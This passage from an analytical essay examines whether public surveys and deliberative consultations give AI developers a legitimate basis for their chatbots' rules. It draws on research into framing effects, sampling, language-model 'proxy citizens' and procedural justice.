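Discussion might help people form views that last. In 2023, Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on chatbots, in which people gave their views before and after discussing the subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports both sets of views from the 1,545 participants.

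This was an actual consultation. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether discussion changed people's minds, but not whether the new views were steadier than the old ones. A participant might decide after a day of discussion that chatbots should not play romantic partners, then drop the idea a week later. To find out, a sponsor would have to ask a third time and compare the participants with similar people who had answered the same questions without discussion. If 20% of the comparison group changed their answers between the last two surveys but only 10% of the participants did, discussion probably made the participants' views steadier.

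The later polls can't serve as that third survey because they covered other topics. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that in October 2024 participants discussed how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalise their help and interact with users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a poll of 503 people in India and the United States, run in November 2025 with companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The questions covered how people should use AI agents and where respondents saw the most value in them.

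Research on discussions gives some reason to think the changes may be real changes of view. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that when participants expressed support for a position during a discussion, their group's opinion tended to move the same way afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but the novelty of their arguments made no difference. If people had only been copying one another, the quality of the justifications should have mattered less.

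Even a view that rests on good arguments depends on which arguments people happen to make. One group might hear a parent explain why a chatbot should never flirt with teenagers, while in another group nobody raises the subject. Both groups' opinions could last for years and still give a developer different rules.

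## Which kinds of unreliability defeat which justification

If a developer cites a survey as evidence of what people value, the answers have to reflect people's views. If it cites the survey as a fair vote, people must have had equal influence. If it cites the survey to show that it answers for its choices, people need a real chance to object. Random instability, framing effects, sampling skew and real changes of view interfere with these requirements in different ways, so a survey can measure people's views poorly and still be a fair vote.

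### Random instability and equal influence

Random instability seems to damage mainly measurement. A participant whose answer depends partly on chance gives poorer evidence of their view, but the sponsor still counts the answer as one vote. The damage may extend beyond measurement because equal votes don't always give people's views equal influence.

Suppose participants who have a view give the opposite answer by chance with probability *e*. The lead of one side over the other, in percentage points, then shrinks:

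observed lead = (1 − 2*e*) × true lead

In the kidney experiments, people departed from their usual choice on contested pairs up to about 14% of the time. At that rate, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 14.4 points. The same side still wins, and everyone's view loses the same 28% of its influence.

The result is less fair if some people are more inconsistent than others. Suppose 500 participants take a survey in their first language and answer wrongly 5% of the time, while another 500 take it in a second language and answer wrongly 25% of the time. If 80% of the first group favour a rule and 80% of the second oppose it, opinion is evenly split. But the survey will show about 56% in favour, because the first group's views keep 90% of their influence and the second group's keep only 50%. Such gaps between groups may be uncommon, since traits such as education hardly explained inconsistency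 in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. The risk is greater when a sponsor relies on poor translation or speech recognition.

If a sponsor replaced every answer with a coin flip, *e* would be 0.5 and the expected lead would be zero. The survey would measure nothing, and Estlund's coin-flip objection would apply in full. Accountability would also fail, since a coin can't raise an objection or judge the reply. Ordinary inconsistency is much less damaging, because an objection is just as strong even if the person who made it would have forgotten to mention it the next day.

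Non-attitudes can do more harm than ordinary inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey answers shift dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". A sponsor that leaves this option out makes people without a view vote anyway. If they choose at random, they dilute everyone else's influence equally, but if they lean towards whichever option sounds more pleasant, the person who wrote the options gains their votes.

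### Attitudes without preferences

Framing effects are a more serious threat to measurement. The political scientist Bartels argues in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003), and in the book chapter *Democracy with Attitudes*, that citizens have attitudes but not preferences. He accepts that people have real values and beliefs, but thinks these are too incomplete and inconsistent to settle a policy question until someone words it.

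Bartels's most striking evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a large American survey. Between 1984 and 1986, only 20% to 25% of respondents thought the country was spending too little on "welfare", but 63% to 65% of a separate random sample thought it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". Bartels thinks both results reflect real attitudes to the same programmes and sees no good reason to treat either as the public's preference. A government that promised to follow public opinion could therefore justify either raising this spending or leaving it alone.

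A sponsor might prefer the question that brings more considerations to mind, but it would still have to choose which considerations to raise. Support for admitting communist reporters doubled when pollsters asked first about American reporters in Russia, and Bartels suspects that most observers would find the higher figure more legitimate, because respondents had thought about reciprocity. But a sponsor can't raise every relevant consideration, and it can't use the survey result to justify its selection, because the result depends on that selection.

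Bartels thinks the problem extends to familiar subjects. Among Americans who said in 1996 that abortion should always be available as a personal choice, 39% supported a ban on certain late-term abortions a year later. In another experiment, people rated "pro-life people" and "pro-choice people" more favourably than "opponents of abortion" and "supporters of abortion".

These examples are less convincing than the one about welfare. The question about late-term abortion described a specific case that people may not have had in mind when they answered the general question. The friendlier labels raised the ratings of both sides, so they may not have changed which side anyone preferred. Still, the gap between general and specific answers matters for AI. A participant may vote that a chatbot should always respect users' choices, then want it to refuse a teenager who asks for a crash diet.

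Very large framing effects are also unusual, as Frankovic's and Silber's results showed. Framing therefore defeats the measurement justification on questions where reasonable wordings produce opposite results. On other questions, it makes the figures less exact but does not change which side has the majority.

### When the sponsor chooses the wording

Kelly's *Framing Democracy* examines what framing effects mean for different theories of democracy. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly ranks the theories by how much good judgement they require of citizens. Theories that value democracy for reaching correct decisions require the most, and they are also the most vulnerable to framing, which can draw people's attention away from the reasons that matter. Theories that see democracy as simply combining people's preferences are less vulnerable, but Kelly thinks they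 also give a weaker moral case for democracy.

This ranking need not conflict with Bartels's view that framing leaves no definite preferences to combine, because Kelly asks how often citizens need to be right, while Bartels asks whether they have a preference at all. A developer that says its rules reflect what the public wants has to answer Bartels's question, and Kelly's too if it also says the public is probably right.

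A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds an objection to Kelly's approach. Even if nobody can identify a correct decision, the framing of a question can be wrong because it discourages people from reasoning or reflects unequal power over the agenda. Framing is therefore a problem for fairness as well as for measurement.

Suppose the wording of a question determines how 200 of 1,000 participants answer, and the other 800 favour a proposed rule by 450 to 350. By choosing the wording, the sponsor can produce a majority of 650 to 350 for the rule or 550 to 450 against it. Participants have equal influence, but the sponsor controls 200 votes. It has this power even if it means well and doesn't know which answer its wording favours.

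The sponsor could give up most of this power. It could draw the wording by lot from a list written by rival groups, so that chance would decide how the 200 voted. Or it could give each of two opposing wordings to a random half of the participants and pool the answers. About 100 of the 200 would then vote each way, and the majority among the other 800 would win by roughly 550 to 450. Both methods would make the procedure fairer, though neither would reveal a preference that the 200 don't have. A framing effect damages fairness mainly when one interested party chooses the frame.

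### Elections and competing framers

Defenders of consultation can object that politicians frame elections and referendums too. Bartels describes a 1997 referendum on affirmative action in Houston. California's voters had banned "preferential treatment" the year before, and polls suggested that Houston's voters would do the same. The city council instead asked whether Houston should stop using affirmative action in hiring and contracting. Either version would have changed the law in the same way, but 55% voted no to the council's, and most observers seem to have believed that the original wording would have passed. If people accept referendums like this one, it may seem harsh to reject a developer's survey because the developer wrote the questions.

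The usual reply is that in elections, rival groups compete to frame the question. In Houston, opponents of affirmative action could argue publicly for their own wording, and they challenged the council's version in court. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, no rival organisation could put its own version of a question to the participants.

The political scientist James Druckman tested whether competition reduces framing effects in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using problems that can be described in two logically equivalent ways. The best-known, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In their original experiment, 72% chose the certain programme when they read that 200 people would be saved, but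 only 22% did when they read that 400 would die.

Druckman had some participants answer after reading only one description of a problem. Others also read the opposite description, or discussed the problem in small groups whose members had either all read the same description or read different ones. People who read one description and had no discussion showed clear framing effects. Reading the opposite description or talking in a mixed group greatly reduced these effects and often removed them. Discussion among people who had all read the same description reduced them less.

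This partly answers Bartels, who doubted that a few days of "democracy camp" would reconcile people's conflicting attitudes. But Druckman's problems were easier to reconcile than most value choices. Anyone who sees both descriptions of the disease can work out that saving 200 people means losing 400. Kelly distinguishes such equivalent descriptions from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different parts of an issue. One question about erotica might emphasise adults' freedom and another children's safety. Seeing both questions doesn't show people how much weight to give freedom and safety.

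Chong and Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that competition between emphasis frames changed their influence but didn't eliminate it, and that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition can stop one side from controlling how a question is framed, but the side with the more persuasive frame may still win.

Kelly's institutional proposals also rely mainly on competition. He supports free political speech, measures against media monopolies, and systems with many viable parties, because parties research issues and present them in distinctive ways. He doesn't propose limiting people to the best frames, since nobody can reliably identify them. He is open to having courts review decisions and experts review risks. He also favours education, although the evidence that it protects people from framing is mixed.

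A consultation could imitate the competition between political parties. A children's charity, a civil liberties group and the developer could each write a version of the question and a short argument for participants to read. The developer would still have some control if it chose the groups, so it would be better for an outside organiser to invite them.

### Preferences that representation helps to form

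Bartels's problem arises because researchers expect a democracy to respond to preferences that people already have, then find that those preferences depend on context. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, thinks the fault lies in this expectation, not in democratic politics. In her view, parties and campaigners always help to form the preferences they represent, so a framing effect doesn't prove that representation has failed. She proposes to judge the legitimacy of representation by its "reflexivity", roughly how far the political system as a whole invites objections from the people it represents and responds to them.

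Disch's argument is a better defence of elections than of consultations run by developers. Even if political actors always help to form preferences, reflexivity provides a way to object to manipulation, such as a sponsor steering participants towards its favourite answer. A political party that frames an issue misleadingly has rivals who can say so and voters who can later change their minds at the polls. Participants in a one-off survey may never hear another version of the question.

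Her view also favours accountability over measurement. A developer that accepted it could say that it had proposed a rule, invited objections and changed the rule in response, but would stop saying that its survey had discovered what the public wanted. The wording would still matter if it hid something worth objecting to. For example, participants asked whether a chatbot should "remember what matters to you" may not think to ask who else can read those memories.

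### People left out and people who change their minds

Sampling skew damages all three justifications, but sponsors can repair the measurement justification most easily. If people over 70 make up 12% of a population and 6% of a sample, the sponsor can give their answers about twice as much weight as everyone else's. This corrects the result if the older people who took part hold views similar to those of the older people who didn't. If the sample includes nobody over 70, the sponsor has no answers from that group to weight.

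Weighting doesn't make the procedure fair to people who had no chance of taking part. It lets others of the same age speak for them, perhaps accurately, but without their agreement. It also does little for accountability. An older person with poor eyesight might object that a chatbot relies too heavily on images. If nobody in the sample raises this objection, doubling the weight of older respondents' answers won't bring it to the developer's attention.

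When people really change their minds, an earlier survey no longer reflects their views, but it doesn't become unfair. Many voters regret their choice within months, and the government remains legitimate partly because they will get another vote. A developer that consults the public once and keeps the resulting rule indefinitely can't rely on this defence.

Accountability may even benefit from changes of view. A participant who drops an objection after reading a good reply has had a useful exchange with the developer. If they use the model for a month and raise a new objection, the developer should respond to that too. An old survey harms accountability only if the developer cites it as a reason to stop listening.

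### Replacing the public with a model

Suppose a developer replaced its participants with an AI model that predicted their answers as accurately as a survey could measure them. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes a related idea, the "proxy citizen", a language model that would represent the preferences of a person or group to inform policymakers without constant surveys.

Replacing participants with a model that predicts their answers would not weaken the measurement justification. The developer might learn more, because it could ask the model thousands of questions that would exhaust a person. The fairness justification would fail, since nobody would have had a say. If a forecaster could predict every vote in an election, cancelling the election would still deprive people of their vote.

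*The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) argues that highly predictive AI polls could be good for electoral democracy, but people would still vote after seeing them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) likewise objects to using language models to replace fair procedures or the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves.

Some people may be willing to give up human decision-makers. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. But someone who supports replacing politicians may still want to keep their own vote.

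Accountability would also suffer. Predicting that people would accept a developer's answers doesn't give them the chance to reject those answers, even if the model produces the same objections as real participants and the developer answers them all. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, distinguish being the subject of a policy process, whose behavior others model, from being a participant who helps to shape it. They argue that simulations can shift authority towards the people who build and commission them, because few others can question the assumptions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulated people because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist. That resistance is part of why consultation helps accountability.

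A defender could reply that a good simulation might include the views of people whom surveys miss. Including them would improve measurement, and ignoring them would hardly be fairer. But the developer would need those people's real answers to check the model's predictions. Luo and colleagues would not give simulations of marginalised groups a significant role in policy unless those groups had helped to produce the calibration data and had checked the results against their own experience.

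Current evidence suggests that the perfect substitute is still hypothetical. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used six language models to simulate 640 fictional Koreans answering eight policy questions from national surveys. On average, the simulated results differed from the real ones by 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. On one question about work and family, every citizen simulated by the main model chose a position that only 61% of real respondents supported.

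The models also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group supported a position more than another, no model got the direction right more than 51 times. Jang and colleagues then had simulated citizens debate in groups of six. Many changed their positions, but in five of the six models the groups reached nearly the same positions whether or not participants could see one another's arguments.

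The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results don't show what the best available system could do. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to bring up arguments and perspectives. A developer could use these debates to prepare for objections before asking real people, which would help accountability without replacing the public.

### Two honest wordings with opposite majorities

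Suppose a developer has to decide whether its model should give an opinion on abortion. It could ask, "Should the chatbot share its view on abortion when a user asks for it?" or "Should the chatbot stay neutral on abortion when a user asks for its view?" Neither wording is misleading, but if each gets 57% support in a pilot, one result favours sharing an opinion and the other favours neutrality.

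Neither majority shows what the public wants. If the developer ran only one version in its main survey and reported 57% support, every figure would be accurate, but it would be misleading to claim that the public had chosen the rule.

Letting the developer pick the wording would also be unfair, because the developer would then be picking the result. Instead, it could show participants both questions, explain the conflict, and let them vote again. If their answers still depended on the wording, a council could choose between the two questions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers for the related problem of how much weight to give different groups, and a similar one could work here. Somebody would have to word the council's task too, but its members could rewrite the question they received, which survey participants normally can't.

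This case weakens the accountability justification least. The developer could publish both results, admit that the public hadn't settled the matter, and explain why it chose neutrality. It would have to defend the rule with its own reasons, which critics could challenge. It could no longer answer those critics by pointing to a majority.

### What publication can repair

Publishing a survey's wording lets others repeat it with different questions and discover framing effects, but it doesn't restore the influence participants lost when the sponsor chose the original wording. The sponsor would do more for fairness by publishing its draft questions before the survey and running the best rival versions alongside its own.

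Publishing the data, as OpenAI did with CoVal, lets outsiders look for underrepresented groups and try other ways of combining the answers, but they can't recover the views of people the sponsor never asked. Publishing reasons helps accountability most, because critics can then test whether the developer treats similar proposals alike, though a developer can publish good reasons and still ignore every reply.

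Luo and colleagues set conditions for using simulations in policy, and these conditions would also suit surveys. The official record should show who made each important choice, the body that commissions the work should not control its validation, and people affected should have a formal way to contest it. A developer can meet the first condition just by publishing the record, but to meet the other two it has to give some power to outsiders.

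Published warnings about unreliable results may also lose their effect. Luo and colleagues argue that even a simulation that everyone recognises as imperfect can gain authority once it enters the policy record, and later become a baseline for other work. Similarly, a developer might publish a survey's 57% majority with a careful note about the wording, and a year later its staff might cite the figure without the note.

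| Fault | Measurement | Fairness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random instability | Weakened; more answers help if errors are balanced | Mostly intact if people are about equally inconsistent | Mostly intact, because objections still need a reply |
| Framing effect | Defeated where reasonable wordings give opposite results | Damaged when the sponsor chooses the wording | Damaged if the wording hides grounds for objection |
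| Sampling skew | Damaged; weighting helps only for groups in the sample | Defeated for people with no chance to take part | Damaged, because missing people can't object |
| Real change of view | Result goes out of date | Intact if the sponsor asks again | Intact if the developer keeps responding |

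## Whether being consulted makes people accept the result

People may accept a rule based on a faulty survey or resent one based on a careful survey. Their reactions show whether they think the decision-maker has the right to decide, but not whether it does. Most research on these reactions concerns workplaces and governments. It suggests that people often value being heard even when it changes nothing, but care more about getting the result they wanted.

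### Being heard before and after a decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, asked 179 undergraduates to work towards a goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to affect it, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

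Being consulted helps partly because it gives people some control over the result. The students' sense of control explained some, but not all, of the differences in their ratings. People may also take an invitation to speak as a sign of respect, which would explain why even a late comment helped.

Having a say can also raise people's expectations. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* defends the older view that people value a say because they expect it to get them what they want, and reports that having a voice does make people expect this. Engel's experiment on voting and taxes suggested the same. If so, the goodwill a developer gains by inviting people to help write its rules may last only until they see the rules.

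### Input that was never going to count

Managers sometimes ask for opinions they don't intend to consider, which organisational psychologists call "pseudo voice". An LSE blog post describes research at a Dutch healthcare institution, where employees who thought their managers were doing this reacted badly. The post warns that such employees may keep useful ideas to themselves and take out their frustration on colleagues.

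The research was a survey of 137 employees and 14 managers, so it can't establish that pseudo voice caused the trouble. Employees in a team that already quarrels may be quicker to suspect their manager of pretending to listen. The Dutch employees reacted worse than the American students who spoke too late, plausibly because the employees believed their managers had misled them, while the students knew the experimenter had already set the goal. A developer that describes its survey as advisory from the start therefore probably risks less resentment than one that promises influence and then ignores the answers.

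### Citizens' assemblies and the people outside them

Nearly everyone affected by a consultation on AI takes no part in it. The closest evidence about nonparticipants comes from research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make a recommendation.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. Participants first said whether they supported paying every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the matter. In some versions, a citizens' assembly first made a recommendation, which parliament or a referendum then followed or overturned. The final decision always went against the participant's preference, because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made.

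Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision. The researchers' estimates imply these average scores, on scales from 0 to 10:

| Process | Fairness: parliament decides | Fairness: referendum decides | Acceptance: parliament decides | Acceptance: referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly, recommendation followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
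| Assembly, recommendation overturned | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Across decisions by parliament and by voters, an assembly whose recommendation prevailed raised fairness ratings by about 1 point and acceptance by about 0.6. When parliament or voters overturned the recommendation, fairness ratings still rose by about 0.5 points, but acceptance showed no statistically significant change. Even when politicians overturned it, people were no less accepting than if there had been no assembly. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2.

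Parliament decided against every participant's preference, so the recommendations it followed always opposed the participant's view, and the ones it overturned always agreed with it. Some people may have found it easier to accept losing when fellow citizens who had studied the plan disagreed with them. The experiment can't separate this effect from approval of parliament for following the assembly's advice.

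Germann and colleagues note that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and watered down or otherwise changed another 37%. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from its 2025 survey and declined or deferred others. If people react to companies as the Irish participants reacted to parliament, the survey would have made people more willing to accept the rules OpenAI adopted from it, but not much more willing to accept the rules where OpenAI overrode the public.

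Companies may not get even that benefit from consulting the public. In Ireland, the assembly's effect was mostly among people with low trust in politicians, perhaps because it gave ordinary citizens a role that these people didn't trust politicians to fill. A survey by OpenAI doesn't offer people who distrust OpenAI a similar alternative, because the company still runs it.

About two-thirds of Irish voters had also heard of the citizens' assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, which is partly why Germann and colleagues chose Ireland. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* reports survey experiments in three American states, where voters were less impressed by similar bodies. On average, they were unsure about them or leaned towards distrust. Explaining how the bodies worked did not make them seem more legitimate, and one result suggested that people trusted a body less when they learned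 that it had heard balanced testimony. A developer therefore can't assume that outsiders will accept its rules just because it publishes a careful account of its method.

People who didn't take part may pay more attention to who did. Pow and colleagues, in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, argue that people judge an assembly largely by whether its members seem like them. In Luxembourg, people who had been neutral about such assemblies or opposed to them became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the members fairly represented their own groups. By this logic, people who can't read English have little reason to accept the results of OpenAI's survey, which left them out.

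### Getting the preferred outcome

Pilet and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries about citizens' assemblies. Support was highest among those who were less educated, felt less competent in politics and were hostile to elites. It also depended on the policy that respondents expected an assembly to recommend, so some of the support was for a particular policy rather than for the procedure.

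In the two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, once people knew the decision, those who got the one they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who didn't. Having influence over the decision generally added little to its acceptability.

Swedish experiments with real money produced a similar pattern. Researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class choose between donating it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. The procedures varied by class and included direct votes and decisions by representatives. Across these and other Swedish experiments, getting the outcome they preferred raised people's acceptance of the decision about twice as much as a better procedure did.

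Acceptance of a developer's rules is hard to interpret when most people already wanted those rules. Suppose a developer consults the public about political essays and then adopts the rule that 80% of people already wanted. If about 80% accept the rule, the developer can't credit the consultation, because most of those people might have accepted the same rule from a committee of its staff. A better test is whether consultation makes people who wanted a different rule more likely to accept the result.

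### The moral graph

One team that OpenAI funded in 2023 asked its participants whether they had found the consultation fair. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the team's process, which collects people's values and links them in a "moral graph". The team tested it on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

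Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. In an interview with the language model GPT-4, participants then explained what the chatbot should consider when answering. Those who replied with a slogan were asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had focused on when making them. GPT-4 summarised each participant's answers on a "values card", which the participant could correct.

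GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants read these stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow in the graph from the first value to the second for that type of situation. They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight if the arrows to it come from values that also have arrows leading to them. The final graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

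The process took participants 15 minutes on average (the median), and most were pleased with it:

- 89.1% felt that it represented them well.
- 89% thought that their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.
- 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants.
- 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values.

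For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Polis, the voting platform Anthropic had used, with 300 Americans in each. The moral graph's participants gave higher ratings than the Polis participants on every question relevant to legitimacy, including whether they trusted the process.

These early results are encouraging, but the comparison changed several things at once. Moral graph participants had a conversation about what mattered to them, while Polis participants voted on short statements. People may have rated the moral graph higher because they enjoyed the interview, regardless of what they thought of the method for combining values. Testing an interview followed by an ordinary vote would help show which part of the process earned their trust.

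Not all of the 89% who thought the result fair had accepted a defeat. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues present the same figure as the share of people who endorsed a wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim than fairness, because people can think their value was ranked fairly and still prefer it to the winner. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

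The interview may also have avoided some of the disagreement. One participant first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The winning value in the graph's section on religion is for the chatbot to consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues think that this gets past ideology to what people care about. But the participant had also expressed a view on a value choice, that the chatbot should advise against abortion, and they can't see from the graph that they lost.

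Participants also did not see how a model trained on the graph would behave. The researchers say they did not ask whether the right people had been consulted, and that a full test of legitimacy would include the public's opinion of the model itself. A study like the Irish one could provide part of that test. Its researchers could tell people outside a consultation that a chatbot follows a rule they oppose, vary whether the developer had consulted the public and followed the result, and compare how willing people were to accept the rule.

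### Which voting methods felt democratic

Other teams in the same programme compared decision-making methods. OpenAI reports that the Inclusive.AI team let people spread voting tokens over many statements instead of casting a single vote. A participant who cared mainly about privacy could put most of their tokens on one statement about it. People considered a method more democratic and fair when it captured how strongly they felt and gave everyone an equal say.

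This finding helps explain why a majority vote can leave some people bitter. In every session the Collective Dialogues team ran, a few participants felt strongly that an AI assistant should never be restricted from answering certain questions. They were too few to win any of the majority votes. Tokens would have let them show how strongly they objected, though they might still have lost.

Some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how the organisers used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still regarded the process as trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with other steps, such as experts editing AI-drafted clauses or a final vote. OpenAI's 2025 survey had human review inside the company but no final vote by participants.

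In the Collective Dialogues sessions, an average of 85% supported a clause under which the developer would regularly expand and update its policy. People may find it easier to accept a rule they dislike if they expect another chance to change it. In two of the projects, taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI's summary gives no figures for most of these findings, which describe people who agreed to take part. Someone who has just spent an hour on a consultation has more reason than an outsider to think it was worthwhile.

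### Acceptance without influence

If people rate a process as fairer even when they speak too late to affect the decision, a developer could win acceptance without giving up any power. Robert MacCoun warned in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that the desire for fair procedures leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

Acceptance is good evidence that people had influence only if they accept decisions much more often when they had it. In terms of odds:

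odds of real influence after seeing acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate with influence ÷ acceptance rate without it)

Suppose an observer thinks a consultation is equally likely to be genuine or a sham. If 70% of people accept the results of genuine consultations and 60% accept the results of shams, learning that a randomly chosen participant accepted the result raises the probability that it was genuine only from 50% to about 54%. If only 20% accepted the results of shams, the probability would rise to about 78%. The experiments suggest that the difference in acceptance is often small, at least until people discover that the organizers never intended to consider their input.

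A defender of consultation could reply that people are not necessarily wrong to value being heard even when they have no influence. The students who spoke after the experimenter had set the goal may have appreciated the courtesy, which is a real merit in a procedure, but showing courtesy does not give someone the right to decide.

### The practical value of acceptance

Public acceptance of a decision can be valuable even if it is weak evidence that the decision-maker had the right to decide. No procedure gives everyone the rule they want, and when people don't comply willingly, the alternative is often punishment or reward, which Germann and colleagues describe as costly and morally questionable. A user who thinks a chatbot's rule on medical advice came from a fair process may be less inclined to trick the chatbot into breaking it.

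Being heard can also improve how people treat the decision-maker. *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) reports an economic experiment in which some participants could state their opinion before an authority made a decision. These participants later treated the authority more kindly, whatever it had decided.

Governments hope for a similar effect on a larger scale. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) calls political voice a key driver of trust in public institutions, based on a 2025 survey of its member countries and countries applying to join. The effect may run in both directions, since people who already trust a government are probably more likely to believe that it listens to them.

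Who benefits from acceptance depends on the rule. If a rule stops a chatbot from helping people poison others, everyone gains when users accept it. If a rule mainly keeps people talking to the chatbot longer, their acceptance benefits the company more than it benefits them. That acceptance also removes some of the pressure that Stone and Mittelstadt value in perceived legitimacy, because a company that has already won people over has less reason to answer its critics.
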